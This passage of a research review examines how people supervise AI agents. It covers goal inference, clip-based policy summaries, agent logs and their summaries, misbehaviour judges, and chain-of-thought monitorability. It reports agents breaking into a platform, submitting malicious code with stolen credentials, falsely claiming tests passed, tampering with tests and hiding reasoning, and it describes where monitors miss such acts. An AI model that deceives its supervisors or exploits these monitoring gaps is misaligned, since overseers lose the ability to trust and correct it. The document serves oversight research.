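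MacDermott and colleagues made a small grid world easier for an agent by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal agent's score for the designers' goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of aiming for that goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, which is a narrower goal than the one the designers had rewarded.

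Rajcic and Søgaard see a general problem in deciding how finely to describe an agent's goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For a supervisor, the task settles part of this question. Whether a robot's goal is to reach the dock or to recharge matters only when the two goals could lead to different behavior. For example, if someone unplugs the dock, a robot that needs power may go looking for another socket.

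The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out the outcome the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing it also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impossible for an agent working on a live system. The score covers only the situations the agent encounters and can change when they do, so a score computed in CoinRun before the coin was moved would not have shown how the agent would behave afterward.

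### Tests on language-model agents

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on the language model GPT-4, guaranteeing an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because the answer changed once medical help was guaranteed, the test concludes that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek that help.

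Another case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. According to the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A sentence meant only to guarantee an outcome can also change how the model interprets the request or weighs different considerations.

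More recent tests use many runs of a task with a known best solution. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The model received a text map of the whole grid and chose one move at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

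They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of all runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without the key.

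Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a much simpler network. They trained it on mazes with more chests than keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. In mazes with more keys than chests, the network made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

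A wrong move doesn't always mean a different goal, because the agent may lack the skill to do better or may have misread the map. To account for lack of skill, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured what a language model could do on its own and then checked how fully it used those abilities in a larger task. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt's team found goal-directedness to be measurably different from performance. On misreading, Arghal and colleagues found that many of GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes would have been correct moves on the map they decoded from its activations.

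### When an agent has habits and no stable goal

None of these experiments shows a language-model agent with no stable goal. GPT-OSS-20B mostly went to the place specified in the prompt, and the key only sometimes disrupted this. But an agent's behaviour could consist largely of habits like GPT-OSS-20B's response to the key, each triggered by a particular context. Such an agent might look goal-directed as long as the contexts stayed familiar.

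Inverse planning will infer a goal even when an agent has none, unless the observer includes that possibility. Langosco and colleagues included it in a test on a small grid, using a method from Orseau and colleagues that compares agents pursuing goals with "devices" that follow a fixed table of responses to what is in front of them. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. For a policy that wandered at random until it came across a memorised route, the probability was only 0.07. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to decide in advance how likely each possible goal is.

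If an agent has unrelated habits instead of a stable goal, its supervisor first loses the ability to predict its behaviour in new situations. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features of a situation affect what the agent does, such as whether there is a deadline in the instructions or a password in a file. Those features can combine in more than a million ways. A stable goal would let the supervisor work out roughly what to expect in all of them, but with unrelated habits, good behaviour in one combination is little evidence of good behaviour in another.

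Intervention also becomes harder when an agent does not represent its goal explicitly. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word. A supervisor who knows an agent's goal can sometimes stop the agent in the same way, by achieving the goal or removing the reason for pursuing it. To stop a habit, the supervisor has to find the cue that triggers it, such as the key on the grid.

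Lead time also shrinks, because a forecast holds only until the context changes. A software agent might work as expected for an hour, then open a file containing a cue that makes it behave differently on the next step. The supervisor would get a warning only if they already knew the cue and could see that the agent was about to reach it.

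## Behavioural summaries of what an agent does

A supervisor who can't tell what goal an agent has, or whether it has one, can still watch what it does. Watching all of its behaviour takes too long, and most of that behaviour is uneventful, so researchers have tried to pick out a few episodes from which a person can predict the rest. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) describe the aim as an effective summary of an agent's strategy and of its expected behaviour under different conditions. Such a summary could describe an agent that has habits but no goals, as long as the chosen episodes include the cues that trigger those habits.

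The early methods picked video clips of agents playing games. A language-model agent leaves a written record instead, which can be too long for anyone to read, so developers and investigators use other models to summarise it.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, rank the situations an agent meets by how much depends on its next action. Their method uses the agent's action values, its own estimates of the total reward to expect after each action, written Q(s, a) as in inverse planning. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

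I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A driver's choice of street matters little if every route takes about the same time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. Suppose a delivery robot has these estimates in three places:

| State | Best action value | Worst action value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hall | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Doorway with a person in it | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Edge of a stairwell | 40 | −60 | 100 |

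A summary with room for two episodes would show the stairwell and the doorway.

HIGHLIGHTS builds its list of important states while the agent runs in simulation. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if the new state is more important. The viewer sees each chosen state within a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of which come after it. The program leaves a gap of 50 states before it considers another, so that clips don't overlap.

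This ranking can fill the summary with nearly identical states. If the robot later reaches a second stairwell with an importance of 95, that state replaces the doorway, leaving two stairwells in the summary. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. The second stairwell's 95 is lower than the first one's 100, so the doorway stays.

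The score also depends on the agent's value estimates, which may be wrong. If the robot never came near stairs in training, it might estimate a value of 50 for turning back at the edge and 48 for driving on. The importance would then be 2, the same as for an empty hall, and the summary would leave out the place where the robot is most likely to come to harm. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. The score also depends on which actions are available. If the robot could throw away its parcel at any moment, the value of its worst action would be very low everywhere, and an empty hall might rank almost as high as a stairwell.

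### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. Each summary had five clips with the score hidden, which were either selected with HIGHLIGHTS, picked at random, or taken from the start of play.

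The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would do so about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high as with the opening clips, which misled people even about the best and worst agents. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game and so looked reckless. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, were 4.2 times as high with the diversity variant as with the basic method. The variant made no significant difference for the other pairs.

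These are good results for choosing between agents, but a supervisor needs to know what one agent will do next. Amir and Amir did not ask participants to predict actions, but suggest this as a future test. Their participants also misjudged how much they had learned. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips for only one pair of agents, and for that pair people were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out.

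Later researchers changed how programs choose the clips. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sequeira and Gervasio tested six other kinds of highlight, separately and in combination. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other methods that summarise a policy by its critical states or by landmarks the agent tries to reach. Huber and colleagues combined summaries with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice.

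Amitai and Amir, in *I Don't Think So* (2021), compare two agents by summarising the situations in which they disagree about what to do. Separate summaries of each agent can look similar even if one agent is much better overall, because both may consider the same states important and act alike in them. Disagreement summaries would also suit a supervisor whose agent has just been updated, because the clips would show where the new version departs from the behaviour the supervisor already knows.

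The best clips also depend on how the viewer generalises from them. Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in *Toward robust policy summarization*, describe earlier methods that chose the examples from which a viewer could best reconstruct the whole policy. Those methods assumed that viewers infer the agent's reward and work out its behaviour from that. But viewers may instead expect the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar clip. Suppose three clips show a robot turning left at a junction, each time with its charging dock on the left. If the dock is on the right, a viewer who has inferred the goal will expect a right turn, but a viewer who expects the robot to repeat itself will expect another left. Only the second viewer needs to see a clip of a right turn.

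### Records too long to read

A language-model agent normally computes no action values, so its steps can't be ranked with the HIGHLIGHTS formula. But the software around the model can log every step. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs, which can include each tool the agent used and what the tool returned. More detailed logs are more useful to an investigator, but they cost more to keep and analyse and reveal more about users. A log may also contain the model's reasoning, which the model writes itself, whereas the surrounding software records the tool calls.

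The length of these records became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). A person reading at ordinary speed would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens. There were also 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. The three investigators had six days on site, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 worth of model access and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

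A common way to shorten so much text is to summarise it in layers. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model cut each run from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. It then condensed each batch of 36 summaries into another 10,000 tokens, an average of fewer than 280 per run. A supervisor reading the last layer depends on two rounds of decisions about what to keep, and the second round can't restore an event that the first one dropped.

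METR's investigators had reason to doubt what their analysis agents wrote. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific instance of deliberate deception by the analysis model but could not rule it out. The investigators thought human researchers would have avoided most of the errors but could not have done the work in the time available.

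### How much the summaries leave out

Developers who use coding agents often read the agent's closing message, which is much shorter than the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims about them. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. A model that tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the message alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

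Any useful summary omits most of the log, so these figures alone don't show that the messages were bad. The wrong claims are more worrying. According to one message, all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Also, the further the agent departed from its original plan, the more closely the messages resembled that plan, so a supervisor may learn least about the large departures, which most need checking.

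Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured what a reader could learn from such reports. They turned facts about failures, progress, risks and decisions from the full records of 37 coding tasks into 4,799 questions. A model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly from the full record, 73.6% from everything shown in the terminal, and 52.0% from the agent's accumulated reports. On a sample of questions that two models had both judged relevant to supervision, the gap between the full record and the reports was still 36 percentage points.

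In one task, the agent worked out that on some websites, changing a password and then visiting from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this. The agents answered 93.6% of questions correctly when asked directly, so they usually had the information, but a supervisor has to know there is something to ask about.

Human annotators found that most of the missing information concerned things the reports mentioned, but without enough detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention made no detectable difference to the score, while adding the relevant evidence raised it by about 19 points over a mention alone. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same total length, the score rose by about eight points. Better writing therefore recovers only part of the loss, and readers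 still need access to the record.

### Tying each statement to the log

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built summaries that keep this connection. Their program divides the task into requirements that someone could check separately, such as finding the year a bridge opened. At each step, a model judges whether the agent is treating a requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence for it, and must cite the log entries that support each judgement. Ordinary code discards judgements with invalid citations and then labels the result. If the agent proceeds as though it knows the year but no entry supports it, the label is "ungrounded". If a web page has already given the year and the agent keeps searching, the label is "missed external evidence". A model then writes a narrative from this structured report without seeing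 the raw log.

On a sample of human-annotated runs, the structured reports scored 0.816 out of 1 for fidelity. The same model scored 0.061 when it filled in the same form in one go. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as an error, so the low score doesn't mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. But in the human evaluation, 46% of the narratives written directly from the logs were unfaithful to them. All the runs were question-answering tasks, where requirements are easier to separate than in open-ended work.

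A report that is faithful to the log may still not help a person find the agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed lists of an agent's steps interspersed with summaries. People found errors faster and felt more confident with a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

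Using another model to check the summaries can be more lenient than using a human. In Vineis and colleagues' study, a human annotator rated 22% of the directly written narratives favourably overall, while a model judge rated 83% favourably. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims from agents' messages against the logs. Their model checker accepted 67% of the claims, and the human check accepted 36%.

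### Reducing a run to a warning

Someone responsible for thousands of runs may only want to know which ones are worth opening. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well models detect misbehaviour in transcripts that people had already labelled. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Catching more cases meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these models are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where someone must catch nearly every case.

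A judge can also have a high catch rate without detecting any faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a model judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Some faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical to that for the correct run. The judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi gave the judge every step and told it to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the correct ones perfectly.

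That testbed was simple and scripted. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which covers coding agents, model judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read a file it should not have. The judges struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle customer transactions, also distinguishes defects visible in a single turn of conversation from those that depend on information carried across turns. A supervisor should therefore trust a warning about one forbidden command more than an assurance that the whole run went as intended.

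### Before the run or after it

A supervisor can watch clips from a simulation before the agent starts work, but the clips cover only situations that came up in the simulation. Clips from CoinRun's original training levels, for example, would not have shown what the agent did after the coin was moved. Choosing more varied clips doesn't help, because the program that selects them can choose only from what the agent encountered.

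A summary of a real run covers situations that actually arose, but it usually comes too late to change the outcome. Even Vineis and colleagues' step-by-step report would have this delay if produced live. It uses the agent's next action to determine whether the agent considers a requirement settled, so it can label an agent "ungrounded" only after the agent has acted on the unsupported belief, for example by deleting a database. Chan and colleagues treat real-time monitoring as a separate measure from logging, and consider it most suitable for clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, because the monitor has to decide immediately.

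Summaries written afterwards are more useful for changing the next version of an agent. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across whole collections of runs. Some of its agents read a sample and propose explanations for failures, and others test each proposal against every run. The final report states how common each pattern is and cites the runs that show it, so that a person can check the findings. Experts who used these reports to revise an agent's instructions and surrounding software raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for experts who used reports from the best competing system.

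## Written reasoning as a view of what an agent intends

A supervisor usually gets a summary of an agent's run after the agent has acted. The chain of thought can be read earlier, because the model usually writes it before it asks to use a tool. If a model writes "the update keeps failing, so I'll delete the table and rebuild it", someone reading along could stop it before it deletes the table.

No engineer built in a connection between that sentence and the deletion, so the text could be commentary on a decision that the network made elsewhere. But the way most language models work gives some reason to expect that the text contributes to the decision, at least on difficult tasks.

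### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token of text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer's computation for a token can use the results of lower layers for that token and for earlier ones. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward along the text, but not back down. After the last layer, the program picks a new token, adds it to the text and feeds it into the first layer for the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this written token is the only way for a result from a higher layer to reach a lower one. Their position paper has authors from several competing AI companies as well as from universities and the UK AI Security Institute.

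Suppose a calculation has 500 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, and there is no shortcut. If one layer can do one step, a model with 60 layers can do 60 steps before it has to write something down. To finish, it must write intermediate results in the text and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. Some of the working for a hard task must be in the text, but that doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. They can by default because a language model first learns to predict human writing, so it uses words much as people do. Models also tend to write out reasoning for tasks they could do without it. A monitor can use this tendency too, but it is less dependable than the necessity because a change in training could remove it.

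Reasoning can also contain things that the final answer leaves out. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding good results, without directly grading the reasoning, so the reasoning may still show an intention to cheat after training has removed any sign of it from the answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

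### How much a model can work out between words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) quantifies this argument. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a point that people can read.

To calculate it, they treat the system as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Gates can work at the same time, so adding n numbers takes a depth of about log₂ n. Adding four numbers, for example, takes a depth of two, because two gates can each add a pair and a third can then add the two sums.

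One example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a fixed function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (depth 1), adds four numbers (depth 2) and applies the function (depth 1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the shallowest one. They exclude circuits of enormous size, because a table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow. They then mark the readable points, including the input and the output. If f_u is the function that computes the readable point u from the readable points that feed into it, then

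opaque serial depth = max_u Depth(f_u)

When a transformer writes its reasoning, every token counts as a readable point, so the longest unreadable stretch is a single pass through the layers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the depth of this stretch is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens. A longer chain of thought lets the model take far more steps in total but adds very little to what it can do between one token and the next.

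Latent reasoning removes the readable points. In one version, the program feeds the numbers from the last layer straight back into the first instead of picking a token at the end of each pass. If nobody can read those numbers, all the passes form one opaque stretch. A model with the same layers as Gemma 3 27B that took 1,000 such steps before answering could have an opaque serial depth of about 11.7 million.

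The table shows how the bound grows for several designs. L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers each layer passes on per token, T is the number of tokens, and N is the number of latent reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of the bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
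| Latent chain of thought | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between runs | No limit set by L, T or D |

A looped transformer is usually a milder case. It runs the same layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies the depth of those layers by the number of loops.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes a passage by revising all of it at once over many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that its bound is 28.6 times as high as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model's if people can't read the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times as high if they can.

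In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that a developer could apply before training a model to decide which points in it count as readable. Roughly, a point counts if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there and its developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed what the output stands for. By this rule, no open-weight model that writes a chain of thought has an opaque serial depth above 17,000, and the figure has risen slowly in recent years. The rule still counts the text as readable if later training turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that doesn't depend on how training turns out, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of the text.

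Opaque serial depth also measures only what a model could do without writing out its reasoning. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, widely believed conjectures in complexity theory imply that shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems, so a shallow network would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But a harmful action may not require much planning.

### Whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

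A model's written reasoning can be long and still leave out something that affected its decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the behaviour. Researchers usually can't observe the true cause, so they introduce one themselves. They add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. When the model chooses D, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor, as a faithful one would.

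Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025 to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often didn't mention the hint, with faithfulness rates as low as 25%, according to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. They answered 498 questions, each paired with one of six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a reference to an earlier answer, and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

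| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answers mentioned the hint in about 33% of these cases, while the reasoning mentioned it in 88%. This gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, but its reasoning did in 93% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in just 19.6% of cases. The gap also varied with the kind of hint. When models followed a professor, they mentioned the hint in both places in 58.8% of cases, but when they followed an earlier answer, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 72.2%. Young suggests that the gap is a side effect of rewarding models for their final answers, not intentional deception.

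The 88% figure probably overstates how faithful the reasoning is, because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that the hint affected its answer. In the cases involving a professor's opinion, one of Young's keywords appeared somewhere 97.6% of the time. But in an earlier study of the same data, Young had another language model judge the full reasoning, and it rated only 53.9% of those cases as faithful. Young also found that the judging method alone could change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. Some models may also have made the same mistake without the hint, in which case there was no influence to mention.

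### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Written reasoning can also lag behind the model's computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They trained a probe on the model's activations up to that point. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they gave the text so far to a second model and asked whether the first model had reached an answer.

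DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B answered two sets of questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, the probe predicted the final answer accurately from near the start, long before the model reading the text could find it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose. A value near zero means the text kept pace with the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, which fits the argument that hard tasks force a model to do its reasoning in the text. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged noticeably even on the harder questions.

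Some of the text on easy questions did reflect the model's reasoning. Passages where a model backtracked or had a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply, though the two did not reliably happen at the same moment.

This lag doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything, just as a student who knows the answer to an exam question still writes out the working. But it is a problem for a supervisor who is waiting for the text to reveal a decision. Boppana and colleagues also compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 of different sizes. On the easier questions, the lag was generally longer in the larger, more capable models, because the answer could be read from their activations earlier.

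### Predicting behaviour from imperfect reasons

Written reasoning can be useful to a supervisor even when it gives the wrong reason for an action. Suppose an agent writes "the tests take too long, so I'll mark them as passed". The real cause may be a habit from training that has nothing to do with how long the tests take. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but the supervisor would still know that the agent was about to falsify the results.

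The relevant property is monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict the agent's behaviour, which depends on the monitor as well as the agent. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that faithfully explains itself in French to a monitor that doesn't understand French. The text may contain all the necessary information, but the monitor can't use it.

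Guan and colleagues, who published their study in December 2025, score monitorability with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Suppose an agent tampers with its tests in 100 of 1,000 coding runs, and a monitor flags 80 of those runs and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Its true positive rate is 0.80 and its true negative rate is 855/900, or 0.95, so its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every run scores zero.

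The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so it is suitable for comparing a model that often cheats with one that rarely does. But it does not measure the burden of false alarms. A display can score 0.88 even if only about one alarm in 23 is genuine, as in the earlier example of an agent that takes 10,000 steps a day.

Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test. In the first, they changed the agent's input, for example adding a patient's opinion to a medical case, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In the second, they chose mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor had to find evidence that the agent had used one of them. The third tested whether the monitor could predict a property of the outcome. In one version, the agent received an impossible coding task, so the agent must have cheated if its code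 passed the tests.

For the first kind of test, they also had to allow for answers that the model would have given anyway. In one of their examples, a model chooses a particular option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, but nobody can tell which answers it changed. The monitor therefore receives the maximum score for its true positive rate if it flags at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the answers that match the hint.

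Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better overall than monitors that saw only the agent's actions, meaning its tool calls, their results and its final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and asking the agent follow-up questions also helped in many tests.

Guan and colleagues suggest that developers could apply the finding about length by deploying a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons briefly. The smaller model could be about as capable and easier to monitor, although it would need more computing power overall.

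The monitors failed most clearly on tasks where a tool or essential information was missing and the agent falsely reported success. An agent needs little reasoning to say it has finished, so its chain of thought may contain no sign of the lie. On the other tests of misbehaviour, the monitors' misses seemed to result mainly from mistaken or ambiguous labels.

The monitor in these tests was another model, GPT-5 Thinking. A human supervisor may not have access to the same text. Guan and colleagues could not test several prominent models, including the Gemini 2.5 series, because their developers gave outside customers only a summary of the reasoning. Anyone supervising an agent built on such a model would again face the problem of omitted details.

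### Newer models can do more without writing

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning might be fragile. For example, the text could drift away from ordinary language if developers scale up training that rewards only results. Latent reasoning could also make the text unnecessary. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

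Guan and colleagues' results were fairly encouraging on the first of these concerns. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, had not materially reduced monitorability in the models they tested, which included some of the most advanced at the time.

The following September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. The main cause was that Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and more often wrote almost none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer reasoning of similar length. But it remained on medical questions that included the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

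Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than with Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test of sabotage, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding the violation. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Researchers express this ability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute that suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the time horizon without written reasoning. The exact time horizon is very uncertain because Astra does so well on the available tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives 150 minutes with one method,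 about 19 minutes after adding invented longer tasks to the calculation, and 9.2 minutes after removing the tests on which performance didn't vary.

Researchers disagree about how far Astra's architecture is responsible for its lower monitorability. News reports said that Astra uses looped transformers. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. They consider the cause of the lower monitorability unclear, but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

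One of the changes is that Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain this change. The ability increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident it did not significantly grade the reasoning directly. The architecture may still have helped Astra do more without writing out its reasoning.

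In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported a broader study of both abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models could do more without written reasoning if the base model, which has only learned to predict text, had a lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

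The result on perplexity is the hardest for developers to address. They could avoid latent reasoning and stop grading the chain of thought, but the whole purpose of the first stage of training is to predict text well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects further evidence that as perplexity improves, models consistently get better at working without written reasoning.

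This is consistent with the finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, which OpenAI found again in its tests of Astra. Developers can still set a model to reason at length, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that makes the reasoning more informative. But as models improve, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks, so what they write will depend more on habits that training can change.

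### How much warning the text gives

Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second and then asks to delete a folder. If it first mentions the deletion after 500 tokens, a monitor that reads along has 15 seconds before the request arrives. Another model could easily read all of the reasoning in that time, but a person would need about six minutes.

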